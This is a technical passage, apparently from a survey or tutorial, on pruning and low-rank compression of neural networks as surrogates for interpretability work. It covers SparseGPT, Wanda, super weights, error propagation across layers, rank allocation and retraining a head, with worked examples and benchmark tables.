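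To test how much SparseGPT's adjustment of the kept weights contributes, one can restore their original values after pruning and rerun the test. If agreement with the original model hardly drops, the choice of weights explains the result, but if agreement falls sharply, the surrogate depends on adjusted values that were not in the original.

### Where weights compete and in what pattern

A pruning method also needs a scope, the set of weights whose scores it compares. With a layer-wide scope, keeping two entries of the 2 by 2 matrix removes the whole first row. With a row scope, keeping one entry per row leaves 3 and 5. This raises the squared error from 9 to 16, but both outputs still depend on the input, and $(1,1)$ maps to $(3,5)$. A single threshold for the whole network is riskier, because it can remove nearly all of a layer's weights if they happen to be small.

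Sun and colleagues found that pruning language models worked better when they compared weights within each row rather than across a whole layer, both with magnitude scores and with Wanda's scores. They did not see this advantage in image classifiers.

Pruning each row separately leaves every neuron with some inputs to examine. It also leaves every neuron with the same number of inputs, so that number gives no information about the original model. If the whole layer is pruned together, a neuron that keeps 300 inputs probably depends on more inputs than one that keeps 10, at least if the scores take input sizes into account.

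A required sparsity pattern can further restrict which weights are kept. Many graphics processors can speed up 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights in a row are zero, so two must be removed even if all four are important. Sun and colleagues tested Wanda on LLaMA-2-7B, which had an average accuracy of 59.7 percent before pruning. With half the weights removed, accuracy was 56.2 percent when Wanda could remove any half of each row, 52.5 percent when it had to remove four of every eight neighbouring weights, and 48.8 percent when it had to remove two of every four. The order of the columns is mostly arbitrary, so the 2:4 pattern doesn't make the matrix easier to interpret.

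Removing whole neurons gives the most readable copy, because each remaining neuron keeps all its weights from the remaining inputs. It usually does more damage, though, and how much depends on the kind of unit removed. Song and Zheng reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to about 18.5 billion parameters in two ways. Removing half the experts kept all of the original's coverage and 93 percent of its single-attempt accuracy, on average over four sets of problems. Removing half the channels in its MLPs kept only 48 percent of the coverage. The comparison favours removing experts, because the model still uses as many experts per token as before and so does nearly as much computation.

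### How far one-shot pruning can go

One-shot pruning removes all the weights at once and does no retraining afterwards. *SparseGPT* reported in 2023 that models with more than 100 billion parameters could lose 50 to 60 percent of their weights this way with little loss of accuracy. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) includes a wider range of sparsities. For LLaMA-2-7B, it gives these perplexities on one of two test texts, and the other shows the same pattern:

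| Weights removed | Wanda | SparseGPT | ALPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.92 | 7.00 | 6.85 |
| 60% | 10.79 | 10.20 | 9.28 |
| 70% | 77.1 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119 | 48.2 |

ALPS adjusts the surviving weights as SparseGPT does, but with a slower and more thorough optimisation. At 50 percent sparsity, adjusting the weights barely improves performance, so a researcher can keep the original values with little loss. At 70 percent, the unadjusted copy has four times the perplexity of the ALPS copy, so the performance of a sparser surrogate depends more on weights that differ from the original model's.

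Newer models and harder tests show damage at lower sparsity. Lee and colleagues removed half the MLP weights of two recent models in the 2:4 pattern and averaged scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, instruction following and programming:

| Model | Original | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.7 | 60.3 | 19.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 73.9 | 65.2 | 9.9 |

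On the competition mathematics, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 75.6 to 68.9 with SparseGPT and to 6.7 with Wanda. In Sun and colleagues' 2023 tests, which used the same 2:4 pattern, the two methods differed by at most about 2 points. Those tests used short questions, while the newer ones need long answers in which small errors can accumulate. The models and calibration data also differ, so answer length may not fully explain the gap. When Lee and colleagues removed only a quarter of the MLP weights, using their own variant of SparseGPT, both models stayed within 1 point of the original average.

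Dutta and colleagues' flip rates for Wanda showed that individual outputs can change while the average stays stable. Any amount of pruning probably changes some of a surrogate's outputs, so the flip rate has to be measured at the chosen sparsity.

These limits are a problem for anyone who prunes a model to understand how it works. A neuron with 4,096 inputs still has 2,048 after 50 percent pruning and about 1,200 after 70 percent. Leaving 20 inputs, few enough for a person to look through, would mean removing 99.5 percent, far beyond the point where every method in the table fails. Pruning only the few matrices under study is more realistic than pruning the whole model.

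Pruning may also preserve some features better than others. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret, on three small language models before and after pruning. Rarely active features survived much better than frequent ones, so a list of the features in a pruned model would over-represent the original's rare features.

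Retraining allows more aggressive pruning. *PERP* (Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues, 2023) recovered most of the performance lost to pruning by retraining a very small share of the parameters. Retraining also moves the pruned model's weights further from the original's.

### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Removing a single weight can harm a model more than removing thousands of others. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one such "super weight" in the down projection of an early MLP in Llama-7B. Setting it to zero raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. Removing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights instead, including some larger than the super weight, raised perplexity only to 6.08 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

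The super weight multiplies an unusually large input, creating an enormous activation. The residual stream carries this activation through the later layers at the same position and nearly the same size, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shifts probability towards very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, while the most likely next word without the super weight was "the", at 9.0 percent. Restoring only the large activation recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also have other effects.

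Magnitude pruning and Wanda are both unlikely to remove a super weight, because the weight and its input are both large. Super weights therefore don't explain why magnitude pruning does badly on language models, but they can distort a comparison with random pruning. If a model has one super weight, removing a random half of the model's weights will remove the super weight in about half of the runs and destroy the model, which makes any scoring rule look good by comparison. A fair random baseline should leave known super weights in place.

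In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.6 to 42,024, yet accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. So a multiple-choice test can fail to show most of the damage to a model that can no longer write coherent text.

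In five other models, they removed the weights with the largest absolute values and found no measurable effect, which they take as evidence that super weights are not universal. The result shows that size alone does not identify super weights. Yu and colleagues locate them by looking for spikes in the down projection's inputs and outputs, so these models may still have some.

*Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes an informal experiment on OLMo-1B that deleted the super weight and then trained a small rank-one patch to one row. The patch recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance without relearning the missing weight. According to the post, training instead produced a different solution spread over many weights. Studying the repaired model would therefore reveal little about how the original depended on the super weight.

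### Adding a sparse part to a low-rank part

The sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank matrix can be neither sparse nor low-rank. One example is the 4 by 4 matrix with 5 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, which is the all-ones matrix, of rank one, plus 4 times the identity, which has four nonzero entries. The squares of its entries sum to 112. The best rank-one approximation leaves a squared error of 48, and keeping only the four largest entries leaves 12, but a rank-one matrix plus four extra entries reproduces it exactly.

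To find such a pair, one looks for a matrix $L$ of rank at most $r$ and a matrix $S$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries that minimise

$$\|W - S - L\|_F^2 .$$

A common algorithm for approximating $W$ as a low-rank matrix $L$ plus a sparse matrix $S$ alternates between updating $L$ and $S$. Starting from $S = 0$, it sets $L$ to the truncated SVD of $W - S$, then sets $S$ to the $k$ entries of $W - L$ that are largest in magnitude, and repeats. Each step minimizes the error with the other part fixed (for $L$, this follows from the Eckart-Young theorem), so the error never rises. The algorithm can still stop at a pair that isn't the best overall.

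With $r = 1$ and $k = 4$, it goes as follows on the 4 by 4 matrix:

| Round | Every entry of $L$ | Diagonal entries of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 1.0625 | 3.9375 |

In the first round, the low-rank part absorbs some of the diagonal, so the low-rank part's entries are too large. Each later round divides the remaining error by four, and the two parts approach 1 and 4.

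*OATS* (Zhang and Papyan, 2024) applies this algorithm to language models. It first multiplies each column of the matrix by the size of its input, as Wanda does, then runs 80 rounds of the algorithm and divides the columns by the same factors. Rescaling columns leaves zeros in place, whereas undoing full whitening would mix the columns and fill in the sparse part. On Phi-3 Mini at 40 percent compression, this scaling lowered perplexity from 18.3 to 11.5.

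At 50 percent compression, OATS turns a 4096 by 4096 matrix of Llama-3 into a part of rank 307 and a sparse part that keeps 35 percent of the entries. These are the accuracies on MMLU at that level:

| Model | Original | SparseGPT | Wanda | OATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 70.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 65.0 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.6 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 74.8 |

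OATS beats both pruning methods but still loses 5 to 10 points. Its sparse part is also harder to interpret than a pruned matrix, because the entries aren't the original weights. In the 4 by 4 example, the diagonal entry is 5 in the original matrix but only 4 in the sparse part.

Zhang and Papyan also split a compressed image classifier into two models, one using only the sparse parts and the other only the low-rank parts, and found that they attended to different areas of an image. This suggests that the two parts play different roles, but running each part alone gives it activations that the complete model never produces.

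*Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal Plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result for the simplest kind of sparse part, a single number repeated along the diagonal. It starts from the fact that a layer of rank $r$ gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only along directions the layer maps to zero. A network with such a first layer cannot approximate functions that vary along those directions, however wide the network is. Adding a multiple of the identity, which takes one extra number, preserves differences along every direction. In a transformer, the residual stream already provides such a path around each layer, so truncating a layer limits what it can add to the stream but does not remove those directions from the stream.

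Chen and colleagues also determine how many layers of the form $\alpha I + UV^\top$, with $UV^\top$ of rank at most $r$, must be multiplied together to reproduce a square matrix $W$ exactly:

$$\left\lceil \frac{\kappa(W)}{r} \right\rceil, \qquad \kappa(W) = \min_{\gamma \ne 0}\, \operatorname{rank}(W - \gamma I).$$

In the 4 by 4 example, subtracting 4 times the identity leaves a matrix of rank one, so a single factor with $r = 1$ is enough. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with no repeated eigenvalues, subtracting a multiple of the identity lowers the rank by at most one. With $r = 100$, an exact copy needs 41 factors and about 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the original matrix. The form saves storage only when subtracting some multiple of the identity leaves a matrix of low rank.

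## Approximating many layers at once

The theorems behind truncation and pruning cover one matrix at a time, but most surrogates change dozens. Take a network of two layers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a surrogate with $g_1$ and $g_2$ in their place. Adding and subtracting $f_2(g_1(x))$ splits the difference between the outputs into two parts:

$$f_2(f_1(x)) - g_2(g_1(x)) = \bigl[f_2(f_1(x)) - f_2(g_1(x))\bigr] + \bigl[f_2(g_1(x)) - g_2(g_1(x))\bigr].$$

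The left bracket is the first layer's error after passing through the original second layer. The right bracket is the error the surrogate's second layer makes on its altered input.

The same step works for $L$ layers. Let $h'_l$ be the surrogate's state after layer $l$, with $h'_0 = x$, and let $F_{l+1}$ stand for all the original layers after layer $l$. Then

$$f(x) - g(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \bigl[F_{l+1}(f_l(h'_{l-1})) - F_{l+1}(g_l(h'_{l-1}))\bigr].$$

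Each term is one layer's error, passed through the original layers that follow it. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if two outputs are never further apart than $K$ times the distance between the inputs. If layer $l$ makes an error of length at most $\varepsilon_l$, and original layer $k$ has constant $K_k$, then

$$\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \sum_{l=1}^{L} \varepsilon_l \prod_{k>l} K_k .$$

With 24 layers, an error of 0.01 in each and no amplification ($K = 1$), the limit is 0.24. If each layer can amplify errors by a factor of 1.1, the limit rises to $0.01 \times (1.1^{24} - 1)/0.1 \approx 0.885$. The first layer's error accounts for 0.09 of that and the last layer's for 0.01.

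Such limits are usually far above the real error. The constant $K$ measures how much a layer stretches the input direction it stretches most, and most errors lie largely along other directions. If $K$ were 3, the limit for the same 24 layers would exceed a billion. The sum also assumes that all the errors point the same way at the output. If they are perpendicular, their squares add instead, giving 0.05 without amplification and 0.21 with a factor of 1.1. Errors can also cancel when a later layer shifts the state in the opposite direction to an earlier one. This rarely happens by chance, but some methods adjust later layers to cause it.

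### How far errors grow in language models

Odema, De Micheli and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs*, measured the squared difference between the activations of the original and compressed models, divided by the squared size of the original's activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, this normalised error rose from about 0.01 at layer 5 to 0.27 at the last layer, so the typical error grew from about 10 to 52 percent of the activation's length (the square roots of those values). The measurement doesn't separate the errors that later layers add from the earlier errors that they amplify.

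The error doesn't always grow steadily from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B at 25 percent compression, the normalised error in the last three layers was 0.034, 0.025 and 0.0007. This measure divides the error by the size of the activations, so it can fall when the activations grow, even if the error itself doesn't shrink.

In *SAES-SVD*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar drift with SVD-LLM, which uses whitening to minimise each layer's output error. The cosine similarity between the compressed and original outputs fell from 0.97 to 0.79 across the layers of a Llama model, so the angle between them grew from about 14 to 38 degrees. Minimising each layer's error separately therefore did not keep the whole model close to the original.

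In *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) tested whether the errors from compressing individual blocks (one attention layer with its MLP) sum to the error from compressing them together. They compressed each block alone, then compressed the blocks cumulatively from last to first. The cumulative error was larger than the sum of the single-block errors, by a wide margin in Llama 3.2-3B and a small one in Qwen3-4B.

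Thoma and colleagues attribute the gap to early errors growing as they pass through later blocks. But a single block's error, measured at the output, already includes any growth through the original later blocks. The extra error must come from interactions, such as compressed later blocks handling altered inputs worse than the originals would, or errors that point in the same direction. If they measured the error by KL divergence, as they do elsewhere in the method, errors that point in the same direction could produce a gap on their own. Two small shifts in the logits that each cause a KL of 0.01 together cause about 0.02 if they are unrelated, but 0.04 if they are identical, because KL grows with the square of the shift's size.

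### Which inputs and outputs a layer should match

Once earlier layers have changed, a layer no longer receives the inputs it had in the original model. Let the columns of $X$ be a layer's calibration inputs in the original, and let $X'$ hold the inputs that the same text produces in the partly compressed model. Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, distinguish four errors that a compression method can minimise:

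| What the new layer should match | Error to minimise |
|---|---|
| The original weights | $\lVert W - W'\rVert_F$ |
| The original layer on original inputs | $\lVert WX - W'X\rVert_F$ |
| The original layer on altered inputs | $\lVert WX' - W'X'\rVert_F$ |
| The original outputs, computed from altered inputs | $\lVert WX - W'X'\rVert_F$ |

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a layer has two inputs with mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and it outputs the second input, so $W = (0, 1)$. In the surrogate, truncation of earlier layers has set the second input to zero. A layer fitted to match the original on the original inputs keeps the weights $(0, 1)$ and outputs zero in the surrogate, so its average squared error is 1. Matching the original layer on the altered inputs doesn't help, because the original would also output zero on them. Fitting the layer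 to produce the original outputs from the altered inputs gives the weights $(0.9, 0)$. The layer then estimates the missing input from the other one, which cuts the error to 0.19.

The repaired layer works better in the surrogate but is a worse approximation of the original layer, because it uses only the first input and the original uses only the second. Like SparseGPT's adjusted weights, the repair works only while the inputs stay correlated.

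Sinha and Fleuret prove that the best rank-$r$ layer for this last target is

$$W' = (W R\, S)_r\, S^{-1}, \qquad R = X X'^\top (X' X'^\top)^{-1}, \qquad S S^\top = X' X'^\top ,$$

where $(\cdot)_r$ means truncation to rank $r$. The matrix $R$ gives the best linear reconstruction of the original inputs from the altered ones. So the formula truncates $WR$, a layer that first undoes earlier damage as far as it can and then applies the original weights. If the inputs haven't changed, $R$ is the identity and the formula reduces to whitening. Matching either kind of altered input also fixes the order of work, since each layer has to wait until all the layers before it are finished.

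Hu and colleagues minimise a weighted mixture of the last two errors in the table, and they permit "moderate weight deviations" if these steer the output back towards the original's. On Llama-3-8B, adding the original outputs as a target lowered perplexity from 16.59 to 12.25, and choosing the mixture separately for each layer lowered it to 11.48. But their rule for choosing favors the mixture that concentrates the most energy in the directions it keeps, which is not necessarily the one that stays closest to the original. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 9.34 without either step, 8.96 when they applied the rule to all mixtures, and 7.37 when they restricted it to a middle range.

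Sinha and Fleuret truncate all the matrices in a block, then adjust the resulting factors together to bring the block's output closer to the original's. This lets the matrices compensate for each other, so agreement between the two outputs is evidence about the block as a whole and not about any matrix inside it.

One can measure how much a layer of the surrogate compensates for errors in earlier layers by putting that layer alone into the otherwise unchanged original model. If it degrades the original model more than a whitened truncation of the same rank does, it was partly correcting those errors in the surrogate.

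### What correcting for earlier errors gains

Odema and colleagues tested two corrections to UniQL, a method that compresses groups of matrices together. The first updates the calibration inputs after each layer is compressed. Their formula fits each compressed layer to reproduce the original outputs from these altered inputs, but their printed algorithm passes only the altered inputs to the compression step, so it's unclear how much the layers compensate for errors from earlier ones.

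The second correction adjusts the layers' ranks. UniQL scores a layer's importance as one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, and gives more rank to layers that change their input more. Compression changes these scores. At 15 percent compression of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, layer 12's score fell from 0.13 to 0.10 and layer 15's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. Odema and colleagues therefore recompute the scores on the compressed model, adjust the ranks, and compress the original model again with the new ranks.

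These are the average accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B on five multiple-choice tasks, where the original scores 73.98 percent and guessing would give 35:

| Method | 15% compression | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM | 57.80 | 43.78 | 39.27 |
| MoDeGPT | 66.71 | 58.15 | 50.94 |
| UniQL | 70.60 | 63.21 | 56.06 |
| UniQL with updated inputs | 70.54 | 62.72 | 56.02 |
| UniQL with updated inputs and ranks | 70.56 | 63.66 | 56.28 |

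SVD-LLM truncates each matrix separately, while MoDeGPT and UniQL treat related matrices as a group. This choice matters far more here than either correction. Updating the inputs slightly lowered accuracy at all three compression levels, and both corrections together changed it by less than half a point. On this model, the first correction also hardly reduced the drift it was meant to fix, with the average activation error at 25 percent compression falling only from 0.01449 to 0.01446.

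Smaller models gained more in the main runs. At 30 percent compression, the two corrections raised Llama-3.2-1B's average from 43.3 to 46.3 percent. But when Odema and colleagues repeated the experiment at 40 percent compression with three random seeds, the model's average rose only from 41.78 to 41.93 percent, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Llama-3.2-3B gained 0.8 points in the same test.

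Updating the inputs also lowered some scores. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 45.6 to 41.2 at 30 percent compression, and Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy fell from 59.8 to 57.4 at 40 percent.

The benefit of updating the ranks depends heavily on the update settings. Odema and colleagues tested two update strengths and up to three rounds of updates. Averaged over both strengths, one round changed accuracy by between −0.10 and +0.05 points, depending on the group of models.

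Hu and colleagues' larger gains may come from starting with matrices truncated one at a time, which leaves more error for later layers to correct.

### Sharing ranks among layers

The simplest way to meet a storage limit is to remove the same share of every matrix, but this ignores that some matrices can be cut with less damage than others. An importance score such as UniQL's gives each layer one number based on how much the layer changes its input, but a large change can have little effect on the prediction.

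Abbasi and colleagues' Zero-sum SVD uses the loss instead. It whitens each matrix and puts the matrix's smallest remaining singular value into a pool shared by the whole model. It then uses the gradient to predict how much removing each value in the pool would raise or lower the calibration loss. If the predicted changes so far add up to zero or less, the method removes the value with the smallest predicted increase. Otherwise, it removes the one with the smallest predicted decrease. After each removal, the next smallest singular value from the same matrix enters the pool. For example, starting from a total of zero, the method might remove a value from a query matrix at +0.02 and then one from a value matrix at −0.03, which leaves a total of −0.01. Each matrix's final rank depends on how many of its singular values are removed. In LLaMA-7B, query and key matrices lose more than under the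 uniform rule, while MLP matrices lose less.

Balancing the predictions accounts for only a small part of the result. With 40 percent of LLaMA-7B's target weights removed, always taking the smallest predicted change of either sign gave a perplexity of 12.0, close to the zero-sum rule's 11.4. Taking the smallest change without first sorting each matrix by singular value gave 88.7, so the sorting matters much more. The loss also rose by 0.70 nats under the zero-sum rule, even though the predicted total was near zero.

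Thoma and colleagues' layer-wise error model search, or LEMS, estimates a cost for every possible rank of every matrix. If matrix $i$ keeps a share $c$ of its parameters, the cost is

$$\text{cost}_i(c) = S_i(c)\; \alpha_i\; (1 + \beta_i).$$

$S_i(c)$ is the share of energy in the dropped singular values, after whitening. The factor $\alpha_i$ converts that share into damage to the model. To find it, Thoma and colleagues compress only that matrix, to a tenth of its parameters, and measure the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The term $\beta_i$ raises the penalty for compressing early blocks. They choose its size and shape by running ten trials, compressing the whole model and measuring the KL divergence each time. An integer program, a standard way to optimise over discrete choices, then finds the ranks with the lowest total penalty that fit the budget.

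With 60 percent of Llama 3-8B's parameters kept, uniform ranks gave a perplexity of 34.0. Optimising over $S_i$ alone raised it to 65.7, since the exact optimum of a poor score can be worse than no optimisation. Adding $\alpha_i$ lowered perplexity to 27.6, and then adding $\beta_i$ lowered it to 16.1. On Qwen3-8B, $\beta_i$ made little difference (15.6 and 15.1).

Thoma and colleagues also compared several ways of setting ranks on Llama 3-8B, using the same decomposition for all of them. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 and average accuracy on six tasks, where guessing would give 33 percent:

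| How ranks are set | Perplexity, 80% kept | Accuracy | Perplexity, 60% kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.14 | 63.3 | | |
| Uniform | 10.61 | 50.8 | 33.97 | 36.2 |
| Similar error in every layer (ASVD) | 12.02 | 47.3 | 47.99 | 34.7 |
| Layer importance and output error (Swift-SVD) | 10.04 | 51.8 | 26.77 | 38.6 |
| More compression with depth (ATP) | 10.28 | 52.1 | 21.09 | 42.0 |
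| Zero-sum SVD | 8.72 | 55.5 | 22.11 | 41.7 |
| LEMS | 8.04 | 56.8 | 16.08 | 44.2 |

ATP allocates ranks using only each layer's position, but at 60 percent it did about as well as zero-sum SVD, which suggests that much of the benefit of a good allocation on this model comes from protecting early layers. On Qwen3-8B, ATP did no better than uniform ranks. Zero-sum SVD had a worse perplexity than uniform ranks on that model at 60 percent (21.4 against 18.0) but the best accuracy of the methods compared, so the ranking of methods depends on the measure as well as the model. Thoma and colleagues reimplemented several of the competing methods, including zero-sum SVD without its optional weight updates. They also calibrated on the same source as the perplexity test, so LEMS's lead in accuracy is better evidence than its lead in perplexity.

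LEMS has a more suitable objective than zero-sum SVD for a surrogate meant as evidence about the original, because KL measures agreement with the original's predictions, while zero-sum SVD aims to preserve the loss on the calibration text. But under any shared budget, a layer's assigned rank doesn't measure how many directions the layer uses. Removing one direction from a large MLP matrix frees more storage than removing one from a small attention matrix, so the ranks depend partly on the matrices' sizes, as well as on what has been removed from the other layers.

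### One operator at a time or all together

When only one weight operator is approximated, any change in the predictions comes from the parts removed from that operator. The operator also still receives its original inputs, so the three targets that use calibration data are the same, and the new layer has no earlier errors to compensate for. Measuring each of the 224 matrices inside Llama 3-8B's blocks this way added only about 17 minutes to Thoma and colleagues' search.

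An operator can matter even if approximating it has only a small effect in this test. Suppose two attention heads both copy a name to the position where the model needs it, and either copy is enough. Approximating either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither would seem to matter when tested individually, but approximating both removes the name.

Showing that the kept directions are jointly enough for some behaviour requires approximating all the relevant operators together. If the approximated model loses the behaviour, putting the original operators back one at a time shows which of them restores it. Comparing the joint damage with the damage from approximating each operator alone shows how strongly the errors interact.

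The joint test should first be run without compensation, with each operator fitted to the inputs it receives in the original model. If the surrogate agrees with the original only after later layers have adapted to altered inputs, the directions taken from the original were not enough alone.

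## Retraining a small head on the copy

Retraining the head is the smallest repair for a surrogate that fails its tests. In an image classifier with 512 features and ten classes, the head has only 5,120 weights. Language models have much larger heads. GPT-2 small's unembedding has about 38.6 million weights, almost a third of the model. GPT-2 small also uses this matrix for its token embeddings, so the new head has to be a separate copy, or retraining it will also change the input embeddings.

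### Fitting the new head

First, one freezes the surrogate and runs a set of inputs through it, none of which appear in the test. For each input $i$, one records the features $h'_i$, the vector that the head receives. The new head is the matrix $A'$ that best turns these features into the target outputs $y_i$. With least squares, that means minimising

$$\sum_i \|A' h'_i - y_i\|^2 + \lambda \|A'\|_F^2 ,$$

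which has the exact solution

$$A' = Y H'^\top (H' H'^\top + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where the columns of $H'$ and $Y$ are the features and the targets. The penalty $\lambda$ stops the head from putting huge weights on features that barely vary. Replacing $\|A'\|_F^2$ with $\|A' - A\|_F^2$, where $A$ is the original head, instead keeps the new head close to the old one wherever the data give no reason to change it.

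Logistic regression applies softmax to the scores $A'h'_i$ and minimises the cross-entropy, $-\sum_t y_t \log p'_t$, averaged over the inputs. This minimisation has no closed-form solution, so one uses gradient descent.

The new head can be trained on the true labels or on the original model's outputs. Suppose the original classifies a photograph of a wolf as a husky, with a probability of 0.7. Training on labels pushes the head towards "wolf", while training on the original's outputs pushes it towards "husky" at 0.7. Training on labels therefore favours task accuracy, while training on the original's outputs favours matching them, mistakes included, and needs no labelled data.

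It also matters whether the head is fitted to the original's logits or its probabilities. Least squares on logits weights errors on all tokens equally, a weakness Xu identified in logit distance. Logistic regression on the probabilities minimises the KL divergence, so it mainly preserves the scores of plausible tokens.

### The recovery fraction

The recovery fraction is the part of the lost accuracy that a repair wins back:

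$$F = \frac{a_{\text{repaired}} - a_{\text{surrogate}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{surrogate}}} ,$$

with all three accuracies measured on the same test inputs. If the original scores 90 percent, the surrogate 60 and the repaired surrogate 81, the recovery fraction is 21/30, or 70 percent. It is negative if the repair does harm and exceeds 100 percent if the repaired copy beats the original. When the approximation has cost only one point of accuracy, a sampling error of half a point changes the fraction by about 50 percentage points, so it means little for a surrogate that was nearly intact.

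Many papers report retention instead, which is the repaired accuracy divided by the original's. *STARFISH* (Maon, Melamed and Shamir, 2026) compared two ways of repairing an image classifier after pruning half of its query and key weights. The original scored 84.58 percent and the pruned copy 82.97 percent. The repaired copies scored 83.60 and 84.44 percent, so their retention was 98.8 and 99.8 percent. These figures look nearly equal because the copy already retained 98.1 percent without any repair. The recovery fractions are 39 and 91 percent.

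Neither number measures agreement with the original. The same formula can measure it if the score is the share of answers that match the original's, which makes the original's own score 100 percent.

### What a new head can and cannot undo

Suppose the surrogate's features are $h' = Mh + b$, where $h$ is the original's features. If $M$ is invertible, a head with weights $A' = AM^{-1}$ and a suitable bias reproduces the original's logits exactly. A new head can therefore undo any shift, rescaling or rotation of the features.

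If truncation has removed a direction from the features, $M$ has no inverse, and the head can only estimate the missing part from what remains. Fitting the head to the original model's logits by unpenalized least squares gives $A' = AR$, where $R$ is the matrix that best reconstructs the original features from the surrogate's. Sinha and Fleuret use the same kind of reconstruction to compensate for earlier damage. A linear head also can't undo most nonlinear distortions, even when the information is still present.

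A case with two features shows what this estimation achieves. Both features are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The original answers "yes" when feature 2 is positive, and this is always the right answer. Truncation removes feature 2, so the old head receives zero for every input, always gives the same answer and is right half the time. Least squares gives the new head a weight of 0.8 on feature 1, so it answers "yes" when feature 1 is positive. The probability that the two features have the same sign is

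$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin 0.8}{\pi} \approx 0.795 .$$

The new head scores 79.5 percent, which is a recovery fraction of 59 percent. A larger or nonlinear head could not do better, because the sign of feature 1 is the best possible guess once feature 2 is gone. Reaching 90 percent would require a correlation of 0.95.

The repair also depends on the correlation staying the same. On new inputs where the two features are unrelated, the repaired surrogate falls to 50 percent, while the original still scores 100 percent. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, the repaired surrogate scores 20.5 percent, which is worse than with no repair.

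The recovery fraction can also be high when the repaired surrogate often disagrees with the original. Suppose the right answer depends on the sign of feature 1, but the original has learned to use feature 2. The original scores 79.5 percent and the repaired surrogate scores 100 percent, so the recovery fraction is 169 percent, but the two agree on only 79.5 percent of inputs.

### How much a new head recovers in practice

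Direct evidence comes from Zimmer and colleagues, who pruned ResNet-50 in one step and then retrained various small sets of its parameters. They found no benefit from retraining the linear head, but they give no figure for it. Retraining the biases and normalisation parameters, together about 0.21 percent of the network, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

They do give figures for OPT-13B, a language model with a perplexity of 10.1 before pruning. They removed its smallest weights, retrained one group of parameters for 1,000 steps on web text, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table adds recovery fractions calculated from the loss, the logarithm of the perplexity:

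| Retrained part | Perplexity, 50% removed | Loss recovered | Perplexity, 70% removed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,559 | | 289,842 | |
| Token embeddings | 9,450 | 3% | 282,834 | 0% |
| Linear head | 2,743 | 20% | 8,400 | 35% |
| Normalisation parameters | 13.6 | 96% | 26.1 | 91% |
| Biases | 13.3 | 96% | 21.0 | 93% |

A model with a perplexity of 2,743 is useless, and the 35 percent in the last column overstates how much the head helps. A model that gave each of its roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,000. About half of the head's gain at 70 percent sparsity only lowers the perplexity to that level. Retraining the head along with the biases was slightly worse than retraining the biases alone.

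The head's result is less certain because its reported size doesn't match that of a full head. Zimmer and colleagues list the head as 0.01 percent of the parameters, but OPT-13B's complete unembedding has about 50,000 rows of 5,120 numbers, roughly 2 percent of the model. Either the percentage is a mistake or they trained only part of the head.

The success of retraining the biases suggests why retraining the head fails. The biases make up only 0.02 percent of the parameters, yet changing them restores nearly all the lost performance, so the surviving weights must still have been able to compute most of what the original model did. Pruning had shifted the activations in each layer, and those shifts then passed through later nonlinearities and attention layers. By the last layer, the distortion was no longer linear, so a new head could not undo it.

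These language-model results come from magnitude pruning severe enough to destroy the model. They don't show how much a new head would recover after mild truncation, which should leave the features closer to a linear distortion of the original features. Anyone relying on head retraining after truncated SVD therefore has to measure how much it helps their particular surrogate.

### Resetting the normalisation

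Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation, both stored during training. Pruning changes the activations but not these stored values.

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, argue that this mismatch causes most of the damage in heavily pruned classifiers. If the inputs $x_i$ to a channel are independent with mean zero, the variance of its output is

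$$\sum_i w_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(x_i),$$

so every weight removed lowers it. The normalisation still divides by the old standard deviation, which passes the reduced variance on to the next layer, where pruning reduces it again. If each of 25 layers loses 10 percent, the last has $0.9^{25}$, or about 7 percent, of its original variance. Its outputs are then almost the same for every image. Real activations are correlated, and after a ReLU they don't average zero, so the formula is only approximate.

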